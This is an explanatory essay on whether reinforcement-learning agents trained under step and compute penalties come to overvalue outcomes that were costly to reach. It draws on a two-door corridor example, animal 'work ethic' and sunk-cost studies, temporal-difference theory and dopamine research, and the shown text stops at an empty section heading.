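# Do reinforcement-learning agents trained under step and compute costs learn to overvalue what was costly to reach?

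## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Designers often penalize effort too, for example by subtracting a little from the agent's score for every move (a step penalty) or, when the agent is a language model, for every token it writes and every tool it calls (a compute cost). They do this to make the agent quick and cheap to run, but the penalties might also teach it to overvalue whatever took many steps or a lot of compute to reach.

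Suppose that throughout training an agent incurs larger penalties for steps and compute to reach outcome B than to reach outcome A, and that both outcomes give the same reward. Later it can have either one without penalty. The prediction examined here is that it will choose B, as some animals appear to do. No published experiment seems to have offered exactly this choice to an artificial agent trained with such penalties, so for machines the prediction rests on theory and on analogy with animals.

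### Two corridors and two doors

Picture a simulated world with two corridors. The short one takes 4 steps to walk and ends at a red door. The long one takes 16 steps and ends at a blue door. Behind each door lies a reward of 1. Every step costs 0.05, and opening a door costs nothing. In training the agent always starts at the mouth of one corridor or the other and never gets to pick between them. Then comes the test: it stands in a room with both doors in front of it and no corridor to walk. (The set-up is an invented illustration, and the sums that follow are worked out for it, not taken from an experiment.)

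A state is the situation the agent is in at a given moment, such as "nine steps down the long corridor". An action is something it can do there, and the reward is the number that comes back afterwards; a penalty is just a negative reward. The return is the total reward from now until the end of the run. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return is

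G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Without discounting (γ = 1), the return from the entrance to the short corridor is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8, and the return from the entrance to the long one is 1 − 16 × 0.05 = 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the returns drop to about 0.76 and 0.11.

The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the total reward still to come from a state, a total that excludes costs already incurred. An agent at either door has finished walking, so the reward to come is 1 whatever the discount factor. Past cost, which economists call sunk cost, is cost the agent has already incurred and that no available action can recover. Remaining cost is what the agent has yet to incur before it reaches the outcome. At the blue door, the past cost is 0.8 and the remaining cost is zero.

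So an agent with perfect estimates has no reason to prefer blue. Real agents act on estimates they learned from experience, and those can be systematically wrong.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Many agents keep the policy and the value estimates in separate parts, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates values. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic estimated, and less likely to repeat those that turn out worse. In deep reinforcement learning, both parts are neural networks, because a table with an entry for every possible state would be too large. A network uses the same adjustable numbers for many states, so correcting its estimate for one state also shifts its estimates for similar-looking states. This lets the agent cope with a room it has never seen, but it could also let the cost of a corridor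 affect the estimated value of a door.

An agent shows history-dependent valuation if it values the two doors differently because of how it used to reach them, even though their futures are identical. The past-cost slope is the change in the agent's valuation or choice per unit of past cost, with everything about the future held equal. Suppose the critic assigns 1.00 to the red door and 1.03 to the blue door, and the blue door's past cost was 0.6 higher. The slope is then 0.03 / 0.6 = 0.05. For an unbiased agent it is zero. It could also be negative, if the unpleasantness of the long corridor lowers the agent's valuation of the door at its end. Before looking at the details of training, a negative slope seems at least as natural a guess as a positive one.

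### What pigeons, starlings and locusts chose

The two-door test resembles one that psychologists gave to pigeons. Clement, Feltus and colleagues (2000), in *"Work ethic" in pigeons*, trained eight birds to peck a white circle. On half of the trials, a single peck replaced the circle with a pair of coloured keys, say red and yellow, and only red brought grain. On the other half, the bird had to peck 20 times to get a different pair, say green and blue, and only green brought grain. After that, the two kinds of trial were identical, with the same wait and the same food. The researchers then let the birds choose between red and green. The birds chose the colour that had followed 20 pecks on 69% of these trials. They also chose the colour from the 20-peck trials 84% of the time when offered the two colours that had never brought food in training.

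The birds' choices did not differ reliably between test trials that began with one peck, 20 pecks or none. This counts against the explanation that the birds had learned a rule such as "after a lot of pecking, choose green".

A preliminary experiment by the same team had found no preference. The colours appeared one at a time during training, and the researchers suspected that the birds had never learned to look at two keys and compare them. An actor trained only on single doors would have the same problem in the two-door room, so a null result from it would be weak evidence against a preference.

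Starlings gave a similar result with harder work. In Kacelnik and Marsh's *Cost can increase preference in starlings* (2002), a bird had to make either four or 16 one-metre flights before it could peck a coloured key for food. When offered both colours with no flying required, most birds chose the one that had required 16 flights. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022) point out in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* that the birds were not choosing to work harder, since they could now get without effort what had usually come after hard work.

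Hunger has the same effect as work. In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik trained starlings on one food source while the birds were hungry and on another after feeding them. The birds later preferred the source they had learned about when hungry, whether or not they were hungry at the test. The researchers also made that source slower, with waits of up to 17.5 seconds compared with 10 seconds for the other, and the extra delay affected the preference. This method is useful because it measures the bias by how much extra delay a bird will accept.

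Even locusts come to prefer food they ate when they were hungrier. The news report *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006) describes how Behmer, Pompilio and Kacelnik gave locusts peppermint-flavoured grass when they were hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when they were less hungry. The locusts came to prefer peppermint. When the researchers swapped the flavours, the locusts preferred lemon, so the first preference cannot have been for peppermint itself.

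### Two explanations and a replication problem

Thomas Zentall, a University of Kentucky psychologist who co-wrote the pigeon study, explains the effect by within-trial contrast. In *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort*, he describes a trial as starting at a value of zero. Effort lowers the value, and food (or the signal for food) then raises it to a positive level. The animal values the signal by the size of that rise. As an invented example, suppose one peck lowers the value to −1, 20 pecks lower it to −5, and food raises it to +10 in both cases. The rise is then 11 after one peck and 15 after 20.

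Kacelnik's group favours state-dependent valuation learning, in which the worth of food depends on how badly the animal needs it, and the animal remembers the worth it experienced while learning. In *How costs affect preferences*, Aw, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2011) assume that each extra unit of energy is worth less than the one before. If the worth of a bird's energy reserves is their square root, for example, a 9-unit meal that lifts them from 16 to 25 is worth 5 − 4 = 1. If the bird has first burned 7 units in flight, the same meal lifts its reserves from 9 to 18 and is worth about 1.24.

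The two accounts predict different results when reaching the reward takes no extra energy. Aw and colleagues found that starlings overvalued food that followed work but not food that followed a mere delay, which fits the energy account. But Zentall's pigeons did prefer a colour that followed a six-second delay (65% of choices), provided that a signal had warned them of the delay. They also preferred a colour that followed a signal for 30 pecks, even though they had to make those pecks only on other trials, when that colour did not appear. A difference in energy spent cannot explain this second preference.

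The basic pigeon result has not held up well. *Failure to Replicate the "Work Ethic" Effect in Pigeons* (Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf, 2007) reported six unsuccessful attempts. Zentall attributes such failures to small samples, birds already used to working hard for little, and above all too little training. The original birds had 20 extra sessions after they had mastered the task, and he thinks up to 60 are often necessary. But in *Extensive Training is Insufficient to Produce the Work-Ethic Effect in Pigeons*, Vasconcelos and Urcuioli (2009) gave their birds at least 60 extra sessions and still found no significant preference.

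According to Zentall's review, the same two researchers did find a preference in pigeons when they varied hunger instead of pecking. Vasconcelos also co-wrote the 2011 study that found the effect of work in starlings. These results suggest that hunger and hard flying shift an animal's valuation fairly dependably and that 20 pecks at a key do so weakly, if at all. That is a likelier explanation for the pigeon failures than a laboratory that cannot produce the effect.

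The better-supported account is harder to apply to artificial agents. The corridor agent has no energy reserve. Its return is a plain sum, and a reward of 1 adds 1 to it whether the agent has just lost 0.2 or 0.8. The square-root argument therefore doesn't apply unless designers build in something that works like hunger. The contrast account is easier to apply, since these agents learn by comparing what they receive with what they expected. Researchers have already built learning models that reproduce the animal results. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* gets the hunger effect from an error signal that varies with bodily need. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules*, a model of monkeys working through reward schedules, predicts the starling result. Both models add something that the standard algorithms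 lack, so they show that a learner can have the bias, but not whether ordinary training produces it.

### Persistence and faster learning

People also use "sunk cost" for a refusal to quit, which differs from preferring a costly outcome in a later free choice. If the corridor agent is 12 steps down the long corridor with four to go, it should accept an offer of 0.9 to leave at once, because continuing is worth only 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An agent at the start of the short corridor also has four steps to go, so it should accept too. If the agent accepts in the short corridor but refuses in the long one, past cost is keeping it there. Becoming more reluctant to leave as the door gets closer is not in itself a mistake, because the remaining cost is falling.

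Biologists have confused past investment with the investment still needed. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* recounts an old argument that parents defend older offspring because they have invested more in them, and the reply that older offspring simply need less further investment. An experiment with mice separated the two explanations. Some mothers had raised eight pups until researchers removed four a few hours before the test; others had raised only four from the start. Both groups defended their litters about equally against an intruder, and less fiercely than mothers who still had eight, so past investment made no visible difference.

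The evidence from pigeons is mixed. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, describes birds that could get food by pecking a green key 30 times or a red key 10 times. After as few as 10 pecks at green, they went back to finish the remaining 20, although 10 pecks at red would have earned the food. Yet in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, no pigeon favoured the key that required more pecks until it had had particular experiences with the keys in earlier sessions, and even then only some did. An agent could well show this kind of persistence without preferring either of the two doors, or prefer one door without showing the persistence.

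Learning faster after effort is also different from overvaluation. A corridor agent with this trait would need fewer trials to learn how the blue door opens than how the red one does. If training stopped early, its estimate for blue might be closer to the true value of 1 than its estimate for red, and it would seem to prefer blue. With enough further training, both estimates would reach 1 and this preference would disappear, whereas a preference caused by lasting overvaluation would remain.

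The pigeon data offer little support for faster learning. While the birds were still learning, Clement and colleagues recorded 85% correct choices after 20 pecks and 79% after one, but with eight birds the difference was not statistically significant. Zentall found no consistent difference in his later experiments, though he notes that pigeons learn these colours so quickly that a small difference would be easy to miss.

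### What a past-cost slope would say about an agent's goals

Much theoretical writing on advanced AI describes an agent as maximising expected utility. The agent assigns a number to each possible outcome, weights the numbers by probability, and takes the action with the highest average. Coherence arguments are part of the case for this description. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives a version in which an agent whose preferences do not fit the description will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money.

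If utilities are assigned to future states of the world, past costs should not affect an agent's choice. If the short and long corridors lead to the same room with the same two options, an agent that takes one option after the short walk and the other after the long walk cannot be maximising any utility function over what happens next, unless it is exactly indifferent between the two options.

The test with coloured doors is weaker evidence, because a utility function that rates blue above red would fit any single agent that picks blue. To rule that out, an experimenter has to train a second agent with the colours swapped, as was done with flavours in the locust experiment. If the agents prefer whichever colour was paired with the long corridor, training has taught them to value what was harder to reach, a preference that their designers didn't write into the reward.

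All of this is compatible with utility maximisation in the widest sense, because any sequence of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that ranks that exact history above every other. AI Impacts credits this point to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Katja Grace of AI Impacts imagines a creature "who cares about whole delicate histories", and such a creature could value the blue door because of the walk that used to lead to it. That description is consistent, but it predicts almost nothing until someone specifies which histories the creature likes.

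AI Impacts sees some pressure towards coherence, which might lead an agent to lose the bias as it became more capable. The strength of that pressure is unknown, and it depends partly on whether the agent stands to lose enough for the problem to matter. When the rewards behind the doors are equal, an agent that always chooses blue loses no reward, so the pressure would start only if the blue door led to a smaller reward.

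A commenter on Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* argues that the case for goal-directed AI needs a separate argument that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and that current reinforcement learning may well supply one, since it trains models on outcomes. A past-cost slope would be evidence against the second claim, because it would mean that training on outcomes had produced an agent that also responds to the past cost of reaching them.

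## Why exact value learning ignores costs already paid

A short derivation shows that if an agent's value estimates are exact, the past cost of reaching an outcome does not affect how much the agent values it. Any bias towards costly outcomes must therefore come from a failure of one of the derivation's assumptions.

### The Bellman equation

The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, splits the value of a state, V(s), into the next reward and the value of what follows:

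V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state, r is the next reward, s′ is the state that follows, and E is the average over randomness in the environment and the agent's policy. Nothing that happened before the agent reached s appears on the right-hand side. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) also gives a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, which needs no discounting. That version sets the value after the last step to zero and works backwards to get the other values.

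Suppose a one-step corridor leads to a red door and a five-step corridor leads to a blue door. Each step costs 0.1, the reward behind each door is 1, and there is no discounting. From the blue door back to the entrance, the values are 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. From the red door back to the entrance, they are 1 and 0.9. The long corridor's entrance has a lower value because the agent has further to walk from there, but the two doors have the same value. The places one step from each door also have the same value, 0.9, although the agent has already incurred a cost of 0.4 in the long corridor and none in the short one.

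Taking past costs into account would not change an agent's choices, even though designers usually score it on the whole run. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the agent has already incurred a cost of C, its expected total for the run is Q(s, a) − C. Since C is the same for every action, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. With discounting, the expected total after k steps is γᵏQ(s, a) − C, and multiplying every option by the same positive number doesn't change their order either.

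An agent that mistakenly credited each door with the total reward for the whole run would value red at 0.9 and blue at 0.5, so it would choose red. Its past-cost slope would be −0.4 / 0.4 = −1. The Bellman equation rules out this mistake because it assigns step penalties to the states where the agent incurs them, not to the door.

### Learning the values from experience

An agent that doesn't know how its environment works has to estimate values from experience. The standard method is temporal-difference learning, which makes a small correction after every step:

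V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in square brackets is the prediction error, and the step size α sets how much of it the agent corrects in each update. Updating one estimate from another, without waiting for the final outcome, is called bootstrapping.

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the method with a drive home from work, in which the value of each state is the expected number of minutes still to go. A driver leaves the highway after 20 minutes and expects to need another 15. Ten minutes later, the driver is stuck behind a truck and expects to need ten more. This suggests that the estimate at the exit should have been about 20, so with a step size of 1/2 the driver raises it from 15 to 17.5. A driver who waited until arriving home to make the correction would have used the actual time from the exit, 23 minutes, and raised the estimate to 19. Neither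 correction uses the first 20 minutes of the trip.

In the corridor example, opening a door brings a reward of 1 and ends the run, so each visit changes the door's estimated value V by α(1 − V). If the estimate starts at zero and α is 0.1, it reaches 0.65 after ten visits and 0.995 after 50. The length of the corridor doesn't affect this update. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for each door would therefore value both doors equally, even halfway through training, if it had opened them equally often.

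Chen and colleagues show that, with discounting, the agent cannot settle on another consistent set of values in which the blue door is worth more. Applying the Bellman equation to any two sets of estimates shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times what it was, so only one set can satisfy the equation. They also show that the number of updates per state that temporal-difference learning needs to get close to that set grows as 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the largest acceptable error. Halving the error takes about four times as much experience, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about a thousand times as much. Unfinished learning is therefore a more serious concern in tasks where distant rewards matter.

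Many agents learn values from several observed rewards plus their own estimate of later ones. The lookahead parameter, λ, ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much they rely on observed rewards rather than estimates. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) proves that λ has no effect on the final values if the agent's observations contain everything relevant to the future. If the observations leave something out, different settings of λ can lead to different values.

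These results mostly concern agents that store their values in a table. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) covers agents that compute each value as a weighted sum of features. These agents also reach the true values if some set of weights can express them. Deep neural networks have no such general guarantee.

Exact learning predicts that the agent will be indifferent between the doors. This is hard to test in a single agent, because one that always takes the option with the higher estimate will choose blue every time if its estimates are 1.0001 for blue and 1.0000 for red. A 100% preference in one agent could therefore come from a trivial error. Across many separately trained agents, such errors should favour red about as often as blue.

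### Agents that adjust their policy directly

Some agents learn a policy without estimating values. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the agent finishes a run, adds up all its rewards, and reinforces every action it took in proportion to the total. That total includes penalties from before the action, so when the agent makes a choice at the end of the long corridor, five earlier penalties affect how strongly it reinforces that choice.

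A proof in OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of its Spinning Up teaching material, shows that these earlier rewards and penalties cancel out on average. Suppose that an agent chooses blue with probability p after paying C. If it chooses blue, the past cost changes its preference for blue by −C(1 − p). If it chooses red, the past cost changes its preference for blue by +Cp. The average effect is

p × [−C(1 − p)] + (1 − p) × Cp = 0.

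Past costs can still shift the policy update from a single run, which makes learning noisier. Dropping them from the calculation removes this noise without changing the average update.

The cancellation requires only that the agent sample its action from its current policy, so it holds even if the agent can't observe everything relevant. An actor that relies on a critic is less protected, because errors in the critic's estimates affect which actions the actor learns to repeat.

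### Monkeys that worked harder after more work

Monkeys do not behave as this theory predicts. In *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules*, the neuroscientists Giancarlo La Camera and Barry Richmond pooled data on 24 rhesus monkeys from earlier studies of the same simple task. In each trial, the monkey held a bar, waited for a red dot to turn green, and then had to let go within a fraction of a second. To earn a drop of liquid, it had to complete a series of one, two or three correct trials, and three of the monkeys also worked through series of four. A visual cue, such as a bar of a certain brightness, marked the monkey's position in the series. After an error, the monkey repeated the same trial instead of restarting the series.

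The monkeys made most of their errors in the trials furthest from the reward. This fits the theory, because an agent that discounts later rewards would also value those trials least. But the second-to-last trials don't fit. The first trial in a series of two and the second trial in a series of three both have one trial after them, but the monkey has done more work by that point in the longer series. Yet 20 of the 24 monkeys made fewer errors in the second-to-last trial when the series was longer. The difference between series of two and three was statistically significant in 12 of those 20. Two of the three monkeys that also had series of four showed a further significant drop in errors.

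Lack of skill can't explain the errors. When the researchers showed the cues at random, so that the cues didn't indicate the monkey's position, most monkeys made errors at a similar rate throughout. This was close to their low error rate just before a reward when the cues were informative. La Camera and Richmond therefore attribute the differences to motivation.

It is less certain that past work caused the higher motivation. The first trial in a series of two comes straight after the reward for the previous series, and a monkey that has just had a drink may be less eager for the next one. The comparison between series of three and four avoids this problem, but it used only three monkeys. Attrition may also have contributed. To reach the second trial of three, a monkey had to complete the trial furthest from the reward, where errors were most common, so monkeys may have reached the second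 trial mainly when they were paying attention. The pooled error rates don't rule this out.

Watzek and Brosnan (2020), in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, had monkeys use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target for varying lengths of time. To earn rewards with the least work, a monkey should have kept going for at least one second and then given up if no reward had come. Both species, especially the rhesus monkeys, carried on to the end even when giving up would have been better.

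### A learning rule that carries value forward

La Camera and Richmond prove that standard temporal-difference learning can't reproduce the effect of series length. V(n|s) is the value of a trial with n more trials after it in a series of length s. The last trial has the value of the reward in every series, so V(0|s) = r. The trial before it gets its value from the last one, so V(1|s) = a₁r, where a₁ is a discount. One trial further back, the value is V(2|s) = a₁V(1|s) + a₂V(0|s), and so on to the start of the series. None of these values depends on s, so trials with the same amount of work remaining must have the same value. The proof allows any coefficients that depend only on the number of trials remaining, so it covers every setting of λ.

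To produce the effect, the researchers added one term to the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) + σV(previous) − V(current)

The new term adds a fraction σ of the previous trial's value to the current trial's value, except on the first trial of a series. For one monkey, the best fit was γ = 0.4 and σ = 0.3. If the reward is 1 and the monkey makes no errors, these numbers give the second-to-last trial (by a calculation from the rule, not a result reported in the paper) a value of γ/(1 − γσ) = 0.45 in a series of two and γ/(1 − 2γσ) = 0.53 in a series of three. The standard rule gives 0.40 in both cases. In the model, a higher value makes a correct response more likely, so the monkey makes fewer errors in the longer series.

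The value of the last trial also rises with the length of the series, from 1 in a series of one to 1.14 in a series of two and 1.16 in a series of three. The model predicts that monkeys given a choice between the cues for these last trials, with the same reward and no extra work, would choose the cue from the longer series. La Camera and Richmond proposed this experiment, which closely resembles the two-door test, but did not run it.

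The altered rule is weak support for the idea that step penalties make agents overvalue costly outcomes. The researchers call it a heuristic, and they designed it to produce the effect they had seen. It also carries forward the value of earlier trials, not their cost. In the two corridors, the rule favours the blue door because more steps lead up to it, but penalising those steps weakens the preference. With σ = 0.1 and no discounting, the calculated values are 1.127 for the blue door and 1.111 for the red door without a step penalty, and 1.113 and 1.100 with a penalty of 0.1 per step. The penalty of 0.1 gives a past-cost slope of about 0.03, but it narrows the gap between the doors from 0.016 to 0.013. The gap disappears at a penalty of about 0.5 per step.

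### When past cost can matter

The prediction of a zero slope depends on four assumptions: the agent observes everything about its state that affects the future, its learning has converged, the total cost is the sum of the individual costs, and the test takes place in the environment where the agent trained.

State aliasing occurs when two different situations look the same to the agent. They then share one value estimate, so the cost of one can affect the estimated value of the other. If an agent can't tell how good an outcome is, or has forgotten because its memory is limited, it may do well to treat the effort spent reaching that outcome as a clue to its value.

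Before learning converges, the agent's value estimates depend on how often it has visited each state and how large its corrections were. Larger prediction errors after effort could then raise its estimate of the costly outcome's value. Once learning has converged, the errors average zero in every state, so they no longer push the estimates up or down.

Under a budget or a deadline, what the agent has already spent affects what it can still do, so costs do not simply add up. A charge for quitting can have a similar effect. *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) represents the bias as a charge for giving up that is proportional to what the agent has already spent. For example, an agent one step from the blue door that has spent 0.4 should accept an offer of 0.95 to leave, because continuing is worth 0.9. But if leaving also costs a quarter of what it has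 spent, the offer is worth only 0.85 and the agent should continue. At the entrance to the short corridor, where it has spent nothing, it should accept the same offer. If designers put such a charge into the reward, an exact learner that keeps track of its spending will correctly persist longer after spending more, because the charge is a future cost.

The last assumption fails whenever a preference that made sense in training carries over to a test where it no longer does. For example, if long corridors had usually led to larger rewards, an agent might keep choosing blue after the rewards became equal. The two-door test also breaks this assumption by design, because the agent has never seen the room. Even an agent that had learned the exact value of every state in both corridors could prefer one of the doors there, and the Bellman equation doesn't determine which.

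## How larger prediction errors after effort could raise learned value

Zentall's contrast account of the pigeons has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. If an agent is penalized at each step down a corridor, the reward at the end is a bigger improvement than it would be after an easy walk. Because agents learn from prediction errors, the bigger improvement should lead them to assign a higher value to whatever came after the hard walk.

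The agent measures "improvement" against its value estimate, which excludes past penalties. The argument therefore works only if those penalties also lower the agent's estimate at the door, and whether they do depends on how the agent stores its estimates.

### The first surprise at each door

Long paths are usually also costly, so it helps to hold length fixed. Take two corridors of five steps each. Steps in one are free and lead to a red door. Steps in the other cost 0.1 each and lead to a blue door. Opening either door gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. There is no discounting, every estimate starts at zero, and the step size is 0.1. (The figures for these corridors are calculations, not experimental results.)

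Suppose the agent stores a value estimate for each position in a table. On its first run down the corridor with penalties, each penalty lowers the estimate for the position where it occurs from 0 to −0.01. The estimate for the door is still 0, so opening it produces a prediction error of 1, the same as at the red door.

Reaching the blue door is no more surprising than reaching the red one. On the second run, each door has an estimated value of 0.1. Reaching the red door produces a prediction error of 0.1, but reaching the blue door produces an error of only 0.01 because the agent also incurs a penalty on that step.

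The contrast argument is also wrong about where the extra learning occurs. A prediction error changes the agent's value estimate for the state it just left and its tendency to repeat the action it took there. Even if seeing the blue door greatly surprised the agent, it would learn to value the end of the corridor, which is missing from the two-door test. By the same rule, a pigeon surprised by a green key after 20 pecks should learn to value the pecking.

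Neural networks can spread a correction further, to similar states. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each action and updates that estimate using the highest estimate in the next state. When an action brings a positive reward, the update also raises the network's estimate for the same action in the next state, because the two states look alike. That action is then more likely to have the highest estimate there, which raises the first estimate again. In the Atari game *Alien*, the researchers saw the expected tendency to repeat the same action.

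If an agent keeps replaying one rewarded step, this loop can push the step's value up to r/(1 − γ), or 100 for a reward of 1 and a γ of 0.99. That limit doesn't depend on the agent's earlier effort, so the loop could inflate the value of any outcome, whether it was easy or hard to reach. The loop can't start at the two doors, because opening a door ends the run.

### When a penalty spreads along the corridor

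Past penalties can affect the door's estimated value if the door shares features with the corridor. Deep networks seem to encourage such sharing. *DR3* (2021) found that the dot product between a network's features for consecutive situations kept rising when the network learned by bootstrapping, but levelled off at a small value when it learned from fixed targets. A dot product can rise because the features become more alike or larger, so this is only partial evidence of sharing. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) found that errors could spread through a wall, from a room with a reward to a room without one.

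In a simple model of sharing, each estimate is the sum of two numbers, one shared by the whole corridor, including its door, and one specific to a single position. Every correction changes both numbers equally. On the first run down the costly corridor, five penalties lower the shared number to −0.05, so the agent's estimate when it reaches the blue door is −0.05. The reward there produces an error of 1.05, compared with 1 at the red door.

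The prediction error is larger after the costly walk, but the blue door still ends up with the lower estimate. Each update closes a fifth of the gap between the estimate and the reward, which takes the blue door from −0.05 to 0.16 and the red door from 0 to 0.20. The blue door's error is larger only because its estimate started lower, and closing a fifth of each gap cannot lift the lower estimate above the higher one.

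In an approximation that treats the corrections as very small, the penalties have lowered the blue door's estimate by about 0.16 after about eight runs. The effect turns positive after about 30 runs, peaks at about +0.03 after 45, and then fades. It turns positive because the door's own number has grown to offset the low shared number, and for a while more than offsets it. In this model, then, contrast produces a small, temporary overvaluation of the door in its usual place.

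A larger effect remains in how the agent divides the door's value between the two numbers. Because every correction changes both numbers equally, the shared number always equals the sum of the six individual ones (five positions and the door). The six estimates therefore add up to seven times the shared number. Once learning has converged, they add up to 6 in the free corridor and 4.5 in the costly one, which gives these values:

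| | Red door (free corridor) | Blue door (costly corridor) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the corridor | 0.857 | 0.643 |
| The door's own | 0.143 | 0.357 |
| Total estimate | 1 | 1 |

The agent has learned that the costly corridor is a poor place to be, so it attributes more of the reward to the door. This makes no difference in training, because both totals are correct. It could matter a great deal in the test room if the agent recognises the doors but nothing in the room resembles the corridors. Only the doors' own values then apply, so the agent prefers the blue door. The past-cost slope is then (0.357 − 0.143) / 0.5 = 0.43, and further training in the corridors would not remove it.

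If only the shared feature carries over to the test, the agent prefers red by the same margin. That could happen if each door had the same colour as its corridor's walls and the agent had mainly learned about the colour. If both numbers carry over, the agent has no preference. In this model, ordinary training can therefore produce the predicted bias, but the direction depends on which features the agent recognises in the test.

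A longer corridor has the opposite effect because the shared number absorbs more of the reward's value, which leaves less for the door. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the door's own number is 0.367 after a one-step corridor and 0.357 after a five-step one, so the two effects almost cancel. An experiment that compared only a short corridor with a long one could miss a real effect of cost.

### Dopamine after hard work

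Animals' brains appear to produce larger reward prediction errors after costly effort, which these models do not. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like a prediction error. *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal* (Tanaka, O'Doherty and Sakagami, 2019) reports recordings from 70 of these neurons in two monkeys. On costly trials, a monkey had to stare at a target for a long time without blinking. On easy trials, it could look around first and had to stare only briefly. A cue then told the monkey whether it would get a reward. The researchers cut some easy trials short so that the monkeys succeeded equally often on both kinds.

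By the time the cue appeared, the monkey had finished the work, and its chance of reward was the same on high-effort and low-effort trials. A standard learner would therefore have equal prediction errors on both. But the neurons responded more strongly to the reward cue on high-effort trials. The difference was small. A response picked at random from the high-effort trials would be larger than one picked from the low-effort trials about 53% of the time. When the reward itself was unpredictable, 19 neurons showed a similar difference at its delivery (55%).

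Effort did not change the neurons' response to the cue for no reward. If hard work had simply lowered the monkeys' expectations, that cue should have been less disappointing after a high-effort trial. However, these neurons fire only about five times a second at rest, so their firing rate has little room to drop and may not reflect differences in disappointment.

The monkeys also learned faster after costly work. In each session they had to learn which of two new cues brought a reward. The fitted learning rates were roughly 1.6 times as high on costly trials for one monkey and 1.3 times for the other (taking the reported log ratios as natural logarithms), but both monkeys reached the same final accuracy on the two kinds of trial. A larger teaching signal should produce this pattern when the reward is certain. In a table-based agent, raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.15 lifts a door's estimate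 after ten visits from 0.65 to 0.80, but after 50 visits both estimates are above 0.99.

The evidence for lasting overvaluation was weaker. Both monkeys reacted faster to the reward cue from high-effort trials, but only one chose it over the reward cue from low-effort trials. The other showed a preference only between the two no-reward cues. Tanaka and colleagues never rewarded these choices, and suggest the monkeys may have learned that choosing carefully was pointless.

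A 2023 study by the psychiatrists Neir Eshel and Robert Malenka and their colleagues, described in Stanford's *The neuroscience behind the sunk cost effect*, tested the effect of effort on dopamine in mice over a wider range of work. To get sugar water or direct stimulation of dopamine release, the mice had to either poke their noses into a hole, from once to nearly 50 times, or risk foot shocks. The more work or risk a reward required, the more dopamine it released in the striatum, a region involved in motivation and movement.

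A follow-up study, *Cholinergic modulation of dopamine release drives effortful behavior* (Touponse, Pomrenze and colleagues, 2026), traced the increase to another chemical, acetylcholine. It found that a hard-won reward made nearby cells release acetylcholine, which acted on the ends of the dopamine neurons and boosted their output. Blocking this process reduced dopamine release only after high effort. SFARI's *Acetylcholine Helps Dopamine Reward Hard Work* (2026), an account by a funder of the research, adds that the blocking made mice less willing to work as the task grew harder, but they collected easy rewards as before.

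Other studies support parts of this mechanism. Mohebi, Collins and Berke studied the same kind of local control in rats in *Accumbens cholinergic interneurons dynamically promote dopamine release and enable motivation*. The review *Neurochemical drivers of effort* cites work in which acetylcholine-releasing cells in monkeys were more active on high-effort trials. It also notes that acetylcholine can inhibit dopamine release through a second type of receptor, so its effect depends on the circumstances.

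Whether extra dopamine leads to learning can depend on acetylcholine. Neuroscience News' *Acetylcholine Decides Dopamine's Role* covers a 2026 study of rats by Hee Jae Jang and colleagues. Dopamine affected the rats' later choices when it coincided with a pause in acetylcholine release. When it coincided with a burst of acetylcholine, it predicted how vigorously the rats moved and left no lasting change in the firing of nearby neurons. The effort signal in the mice involves a burst of acetylcholine. If the same rule holds there, the extra dopamine may help a mouse keep working without teaching it that the reward is worth more. But the two studies recorded from different parts of the striatum, so the rule may not carry over. Neither mouse study, as described, later let the animals choose freely between a reward they had worked hard for and an equal one they had got easily.

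Past effort can also make animals more willing to work without changing how they value the reward. Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz (2023), in *Worth the work?*, had two monkeys choose between amounts of juice that required them to move a joystick against different levels of resistance. The monkeys accepted hard options more readily after recent hard work. A model in which the monkeys judged effort against a running expectation of effort explained this. This adaptation could keep an agent working, but would not make it prefer the blue door when neither door requires effort.

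### Effort and learning rates in people

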